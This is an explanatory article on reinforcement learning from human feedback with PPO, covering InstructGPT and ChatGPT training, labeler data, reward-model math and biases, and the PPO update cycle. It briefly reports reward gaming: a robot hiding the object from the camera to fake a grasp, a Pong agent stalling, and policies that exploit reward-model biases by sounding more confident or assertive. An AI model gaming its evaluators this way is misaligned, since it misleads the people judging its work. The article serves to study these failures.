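# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: how it trained ChatGPT-era models and what it did to their writing

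## What the method is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the first model is then trained further to write answers that the second model scores highly. The American company OpenAI used the method in 2022 to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last stage. The modern form of RLHF comes from earlier experiments with simulated robots and video games.

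### Predicting text and answering a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. To write, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It treats a request like any other text, continuing it with whatever would be likely to come next on a page where those words appeared.

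OpenAI illustrated the gap with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences." Its base model, GPT-3, continued with similar prompts to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a 6-year-old, in output reproduced by the technology site The Decoder. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began its answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". On a web page, a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises, so more prompts were a reasonable continuation.

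The base model may already have the knowledge that a request calls for. Lambert (2026), in *RLHF Book*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. OpenAI, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described its training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by careful prompting.

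In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, while the final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took 60. They also warned against reading too much into single outputs. In one example, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code by turning it into four multiple-choice options, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time.

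### The three steps

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives scores for them and shifts towards what scored well. Lambert explains the terms with a thermostat, whose actions are to turn the heater on or off. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and its policy is the rule that picks an action at each temperature. The policy starts random, and over many trials the choices that brought reward become more frequent.

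With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* describes an action as the choice of one token, often from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The reward is harder to obtain, because no instrument can measure whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, and paying people to judge every answer the model tries in training would cost far too much. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT therefore uses a limited number of human judgements to build an automatic way to score answers.

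The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the developers train the base model on them with the same objective as in pretraining, predicting the next token. The model then answers questions like an assistant, because every example in this step had that form.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developers use these rankings to train a reward model, another language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the writing and ranking for InstructGPT.

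In the third step, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and PPO changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person reads the answers at this stage. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, and a separate penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Without that penalty, the policy can write gibberish that still gets a high score, according to Hugging Face's guide. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the second and third steps.

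### From video games to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained software agents on human ratings since at least 2008. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea practical for large neural networks. They were interested in tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team asked for choices because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them numerical scores. With 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games proved harder, and even 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The team also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no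 one had written a reward, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The same experiments produced early failures. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. In a post about the work, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging the clip.

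Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text, using PPO to train a version of GPT-2 as the policy. They first trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Training with 5,000 human comparisons was enough to make people prefer its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The policy made two million attempts during training, which the reward model scored in place of people.

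The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the source, and 71% of those in its summaries of Reddit posts. The labelers (the people paid to judge the texts) preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, and they liked a baseline that repeated the source's first three sentences slightly better than the model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labelers had judged a different kind of quality from the one they wanted. Copied text is quick to check for accuracy, so a labeler in a hurry could reward copying. Copying did help keep the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own count, 29 of 30 news summaries from the model were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that had only imitated human summaries.

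Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded mainly by working more closely with their labelers. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. The resulting model, again trained with PPO, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries accounted for about a third of their larger PPO model's lead over imitation, but after the team corrected for length, people still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

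With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the recipe to almost anything a customer might type. It announced the work on 27 January 2022 and released the paper more widely in March. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models it was then selling used the same human data but a "slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. A model called InstructGPT was therefore not necessarily trained with PPO.

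ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT but collecting the data somewhat differently. For the supervised step, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. For the reward model, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times, starting from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI gave no dataset sizes, settings or test results in the post, so any numbers on how this kind of training works have to come from InstructGPT and from other groups' experiments.

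### Imitation, learned preferences and PPO

At least three things changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and each can occur without the others. People often call all of it "RLHF", which is too broad a term for explaining what shaped the models' writing.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that its objective makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. A reward model scores the answer as a whole. Optimising against it also gives the policy information about which answers to avoid, as Lambert notes, whereas imitation only gives it answers to copy. A policy trained this way can write answers that people prefer to the examples it started from, as happened with the Reddit summaries.

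The stages also affect each other. When Ziegler and colleagues ran their preference training on a model that had first imitated human summaries, copying fell from 98% of sentences to 30% on news and from 71% to 6% on Reddit, with the same algorithm and the same amount of human feedback. A habit that appears after RLHF may therefore depend a good deal on the starting model.

PPO is one of several reinforcement learning algorithms that can do the optimising in RLHF. Christiano and colleagues used two others, and according to Hugging Face, DeepMind also used a different one for a language model. Some later methods don't use a separate reward model. PPO can also run without human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues did this as a test, taking the reward from a program that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Judges asked to pick the more cheerful continuation chose the model trained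 on human comparisons over the one trained on the program's reward 77% of the time. Both models were trained with PPO, so the difference must come largely from the reward.

Comparing ChatGPT with a base model therefore cannot isolate the effect of PPO, or even of RLHF as a whole. That requires experiments that change one part of training and keep the rest the same. The problem has grown since 2022 because RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after building the base model. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

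### Why persuasion comes into it

This training increases how much a person is predicted to approve of the model's text. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. Labelers often judge a text without being able to know for certain whether it is true. The training tends to strengthen any feature of the text that makes approval more likely, whether it makes the answer better or only makes it look better.

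In its post launching ChatGPT, OpenAI listed wordiness among the model's faults and attributed it partly to trainers who preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive". OpenAI also said that plausible but wrong answers were hard to remove because reinforcement learning at that time had "no source of truth" to check answers against.

The InstructGPT paper shows how two models answered a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 responded with a mock-mystical dialogue about the taste of smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote a sober paragraph saying that "some experts believe" sock-eating helps the brain out of its altered state, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. Few readers would take GPT-3's answer seriously, but InstructGPT's reads like a reference work. The example is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding approval,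 because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to show a weakness and suspected that the cause was a shortage of trick questions in the training data.

Approving of a text is also different from being persuaded by it. A person can prefer the clearer of two arguments while agreeing with neither. The labelers in these projects decided which of several answers was better, but they did not report whether any answer had changed their beliefs.

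## Collecting human judgements and training the reward model

OpenAI recruited about 40 labelers for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and tested candidates before hiring them. The reward model learned only from the labelers' choices, so anything they overlooked or overvalued could pass into the finished model.

### The labelers and their instructions

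In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to customers' prompts and wrote replies to a few sensitive requests. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own and marked the replies out of 7. They looked for about 75% agreement and an average mark of 6, but did not apply either cutoff strictly. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Of the 19 labelers who later answered an anonymous survey, three-quarters were under 35, almost 90% had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

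Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on a web page. People had rarely given plain instructions to GPT-3, so labelers wrote prompts of this kind for the very first version. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and never split a user's prompts between the training and test data. More than 96% of the data was in English. Nearly half of the comparison prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and another 11% asked for ideas, and neither kind of request has a single correct answer that a labeler could look up.

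The prompts went into three datasets. Labelers wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and ranked answers to about 33,000 for the reward model. A further 31,000, all from customers, had no human labels and were used for PPO.

For each ranking, a labeler saw one prompt with 4 to 9 answers, most of them from SFT models and some from models already trained with PPO. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or failure to follow the instruction, and then ranked the answers, with ties welcome. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison.

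Training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The figure was 77.3% in a separate group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and whose work it kept out of the training data. With a different labeler, more than a quarter of the recorded preferences could therefore have been reversed. Because each comparison had only one label, there is no way to tell from the data which ones.

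OpenAI also evaluated InstructGPT by a stricter standard than the one its reward model learned. It told labelers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they could properly rank a useful answer with a mistake in it above a more careful but less useful one. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues described as what they really cared about. They had left this priority out of training because it would have meant teaching the model when to refuse a request.

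Labeling instructions can also shape style. OpenAI asked its labelers to reward "epistemic humility", which meant admitting what is uncertain. When someone asked the trained model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had favored hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

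### From choices to scores

Rankings show which answer is better, but PPO needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get from one to the other is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$, which must be positive, and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the derivation in *RLHF Book* replaces each strength with the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

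$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities together is awkward, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and change the sign so that a lower number is better. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ is

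$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If the labeler did choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. To reduce the loss, each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 when the prediction was right and 0.73 when it was wrong, so wrong predictions change the scores more.

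The formula assumes that one number can represent an answer's quality for everyone. If four out of five labelers prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, the best-fitting score for the detailed answer is 1.39 higher, and the fifth labeler's preference only narrows the gap. The loss also treats slight and strong preferences the same. Meta tried to account for the difference when it trained its Llama 2 models, by requiring a larger gap in scores where the labeler's preference was stronger. It dropped this method for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk, according to *RLHF Book*.

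### Several pairs from one ranking

Bradley and Terry's model works on pairs, so OpenAI had to split each ranking into pairs. A labeler who ranks four answers A, B, C and D has compared six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36. Reading nine answers once takes much less work than judging 36 pairs separately. The 33,000 ranked prompts could therefore supply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI threw out the ties.

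These pairs are far from independent, because in a ranking of nine, every answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model trained repeatedly on the same answers and overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it memorised its training examples and became worse at judging new ones. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update, and averaged their losses. Each answer then contributes to one update instead of eight, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with six. This also saves computation, because the reward model processes each answer only once. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

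### Practical choices

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, with a small one that outputs the score. The copy can already read prompts and answers, so it only has to learn from the comparisons how to score them. OpenAI's final reward model for InstructGPT instead began as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks, mostly for historical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from the SFT model or from plain GPT-3.

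The reward model produces a number at every token, but developers use only the one at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so this is the first number based on the whole answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts, using open models, and shows the numbers along one summary. Nearly all of them were negative, some close to −7, and the one at the end was 0.65. The earlier numbers are meaningless because training doesn't use them. The end-of-text token therefore has to be present and correctly marked in the data.

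The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above a typical human-written one. A single score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. On one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave −6.7 to the base model's output, −3.4 to the SFT model's summary and −1.7 to the poster's own. By the sigmoid formula, the 1.7-point gap between the two summaries corresponds to a predicted chance of about 85% that people would choose the poster's.

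OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for all its policies, including the one with 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters sometimes fitted the comparisons better, but its training was unstable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. OpenAI made only one pass over the comparison data because a second quickly led to overfitting. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference.

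### Accuracy and calibration

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of people whose judgements they were not trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared.

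An accuracy of 72.4% is about as high as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, but a higher accuracy may be possible. If labelers would split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree 73% of the time, yet a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a given labeler 84% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could match a given labeler more often than that. OpenAI's data has only one label per comparison, so it isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

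Larger reward models did better in the open reproduction. Huang and colleagues measured 62.8% accuracy with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. Their test was hard because its summaries came from 241 pairings of models, while the training data had only 47. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of comparisons. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch, which is close to chance, and 77.1% on another.

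Accuracy depended heavily on how sure the labeler had been. The largest model was right 76.5% of the time on comparisons marked 9 for confidence, but only about 58% of the time, little better than chance, on those marked 4 or 6. It was also right 79.5% of the time on those marked 1, which puzzled Huang and colleagues, who read 1 as very low confidence. A likelier explanation is that the scale ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was, so 1 and 9 both marked easy choices. That would also explain why no comparisons were marked 5.

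A calibration plot tests whether score differences predict people's choices as the formula implies. It groups pairs of answers by score difference and shows how often people chose the higher-scoring answer. For a well-calibrated model, that is 73% of pairs with a difference of 1 and 95% of pairs with a difference of 3. In the reproduction, accuracy rose with the difference but did not follow the predicted curve closely. Huang and colleagues say the varied test data was probably the cause.

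Calibration matters because PPO uses the scores themselves, not only their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. For example, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the weight on the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

### What wins a quick judgement

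A labeler can see at once whether an answer is fluent, confident and neatly laid out, but takes much longer to find a false statement in it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how this affects ratings. They had one group of paid online workers rate the quality of 900 texts by their own criteria, and another group check the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less.

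Workers' first impressions of an answer affected their other judgements of it. In some cases the team showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but did not affect whether its statements were true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked these answers as less factual.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, or to use simple or complex language. They also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

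| Style of answer | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the workers found errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, and the cautious answers were shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The workers judged several times as many answers. Complex language did not lead workers to miss factual errors in the same way, but it did lead them to miss repetition.

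Answers that people found more assertive or complex also got higher quality ratings, with correlations of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good answers may come across as confident, so the correlations alone do not prove that tone raised the ratings. The hidden instructions give better evidence. Asking for assertive or complex answers raised the ratings slightly, and the cautious answers got the lowest ratings. Workers also liked longer answers, until they became repetitive.

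Hosking and colleagues told the workers who looked for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. When people looked for specific errors before giving a quality rating, their ratings followed the errors more closely. OpenAI's labelers also went through a list of faults before they ranked anything, which may have reduced the problem for InstructGPT, though nobody has measured by how much.

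### How the reward model takes over a bias

The comparisons used to train a reward model record which answer won, but not why. If confident or neatly formatted answers win slightly more often, the model learns to give confidence and formatting some weight because they help predict the winner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a public dataset used to train many reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

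The team then tested four reward models trained on that dataset, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. In a pair about the benefits of exercise, one answer said that it helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the other said that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models gave the higher score to the answer that most judges had rejected in more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. For structure, their scores conflicted with the judges' choices only about 15% of the time, because people also liked the lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims do well in training data because they are hard to prove wrong.

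Counts like these exaggerate the strength of a bias in one respect, because they ignore the size of the score difference. A perfectly calibrated reward model that had learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would score the jargon version only 0.18 points higher, but if the two answers were otherwise identical, it would do so every time. A weak preference in the data can thus become a consistent difference in reward, which PPO can exploit even if it is small.

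Newer reward models still have biases of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a widely used ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. InstructGPT's reward model had apparently learned the opposite preference from OpenAI's labelers, so the direction of this bias must depend on the training data and the instructions behind it.

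Reward models also differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model pad them to 477 words. The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but often chose the padded ones over wrong answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected data to remove a preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored a correct option differently depending on its place in a list. They also rewarded or penalised text that resembled the writing of particular language models, an effect that explained about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average and up to 16% for a single model.

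Some of these faults have a simple remedy. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones to get a direction that represented hedging. Removing that direction before the model computed its score reduced the bias against hedging, and the same method worked for biases involving length and position. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at about 70%. The method did not work for the preference for answers that agree with the user, because that preference was too closely linked to useful information.

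### Checks that reveal a bias

Testing a reward model on held-out labelers shows whether it has learned the habits of particular people, but not whether it has learned a habit that nearly everyone has. If all labelers trust assertive answers too much, a reward model that overrates those answers will predict new labelers' choices very well. A calibration plot has the same limitation when it compares the model's predictions with labelers' choices.

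Pairs of answers that differ in one feature can expose a shared bias if something other than a quick judgement determines which answer is better. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers for most of their tests, so it is unclear how far their results apply to essays or advice. Such pairs are also hard to make, because a model asked to add jargon to an answer will change other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites so that both would carry any side effects of rewriting.

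*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a ready-made test of this type, with separate sets of pairs for seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes a count of line breaks to see whether a reward model favours answers with many paragraphs.

A reward model can pass such tests and still reward the wrong behaviour in training, because training produces answers unlike those in any fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one of the reward models that Fein's team had tested, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs they subtracted points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter but more confident, and fewer answers to open-ended factual questions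 were right. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The policy could no longer gain reward by writing longer answers, so it gained reward by sounding more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend judging a corrected reward model by the answers it leads to. Developers can train a policy against it, or draw many answers from an existing model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can then measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness together in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections the paper reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another.

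## Running PPO against the reward model, step by step

Once the reward model can score answers, PPO uses the scores to change the policy. Training repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
3. The training program subtracts a small penalty at every token where the policy has moved away from the SFT model.
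4. A value model, which predicts how well an answer will turn out, is the yardstick for judging whether each token made the result better or worse than expected.
5. PPO makes the better tokens more probable and the worse ones less probable, within a limit, and the next batch begins.

An episode is one prompt with one answer. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, according to Ouyang and colleagues, so it repeated the cycle about 500 times.

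### Four models in memory

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes four language models that PPO has to keep available at once. The policy writes the answers and is the only one that users will see. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO began, and the program uses its probabilities for the policy's text to calculate the penalty. The reward model, also frozen, scores the answers. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.

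The four models take up a lot of memory. Huang and colleagues ran their open reproduction on machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors, but for their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, they still had to move the reference and reward models out of the processors' memory. InstructGPT's largest policy and its reference model each had 175 billion parameters, while the reward and value models had only 6 billion each. Using the same two small models with every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

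### What the training maximises

InstructGPT's training raised the following quantity, in which $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\phi$ the policy and $E$ an average:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The second uses the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this logarithm is the KL divergence, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of reward to subtract per unit of divergence. The last term keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text, and OpenAI left it out when training some of its models.

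The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the program can apply the penalty token by token. Suppose the policy gave the token it chose a probability of 0.6, where the SFT model would have given 0.3. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is 0.69, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty subtracts 0.035 points from the reward. If the policy gives a token half the SFT model's probability, the same formula adds 0.035 points. On average, the additions cannot outweigh the subtractions, because a KL divergence is never negative.

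The reward model gives its score only at the end-of-text token. In one summary for which Huang and colleagues printed every reward, the last token received 4.50 from the reward model, while the others received only their penalties. If the logarithms for such a summary add up to 10, the total penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given point to the end of the answer. For the whole answer, it is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0.

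A total of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write that exact summary. The penalty for this is half a point, and by the reward model's formula a half-point lead corresponds to winning only 62% of comparisons. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty would have been 0.2 points. A modest gain in score can therefore outweigh the penalty for a considerable change in wording, so the choice of $\beta$ matters a lot.

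### Writing and scoring the answers

The policy has to write with some randomness, since it can only learn about answers it tries. A setting called temperature controls how much. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a temperature of 1, which follows the model's probabilities exactly. Huang and colleagues used 0.7, which favours the more likely tokens.

Some answers reach the maximum length without an end-of-text token, and the reward model cannot properly score them. Huang and colleagues always had the policy produce 53 tokens and then discarded everything after the first end-of-text token. If there was none, they gave the answer a score of −1 regardless of its content. The penalty also teaches the policy to finish within the token limit.

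The −1 only works as a penalty if finished answers usually score higher. Human-written summaries average 0 on this scale, so −1 is a reasonable choice, but a summary that would have scored −3 would score higher without an ending. RLHF software commonly offers this kind of penalty. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* sets the penalty for a missing end-of-text token to 1.

The same trouble can start earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Training programs fill short texts up to a standard length with a padding token, and developers often use the end-of-text token for this. The program then ignores every copy of that token, including the one that marks the real end, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token and found that their trained models always ended their summaries.

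### How much each token contributed

A summary with a return of 4.0 scored well, but the return doesn't show which tokens helped. The score may not even be good for that prompt, since some posts are so easy to summarise that nearly any attempt scores highly. PPO therefore uses a value model to predict the return at each point from the text so far. A token's advantage is how much better or worse things went after it than the value model predicted. Lambert explains that subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the chosen token makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

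Write $V_t$ for the value model's prediction just before token $t$, and $R_t$ for the reward at that token, which is its penalty plus, for the last token, the score. The surprise at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Generalised advantage estimation adds up this surprise and the later ones, giving less weight to those further away:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

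The general formula also has a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. InstructGPT and the open reproduction both set it to 1, so it has no effect. Discounting makes sense for a robot, where a reward now may be worth more than one in an hour. Lambert points out that a reward model scores the whole answer, so there is no good reason for the score to count less for the first word than for the last.

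The table shows the advantages for three values of $\lambda$, using an invented three-token answer that ends with a score of 3.0. The example ignores the penalties.

| Token | Predicted return before it | Surprise | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.90 | +1.0 |
| Second | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.43 | +0.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

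The second token lowered the prediction from 2.5 to 1.5. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO uses only this change in the prediction, so it makes the token less probable. With $\lambda = 1$, it compares the final result with the 2.5 predicted before the token, and makes the token more probable because the result was better. Predictions can be systematically wrong, and a single result depends a good deal on luck, so developers choose a value in between. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default.

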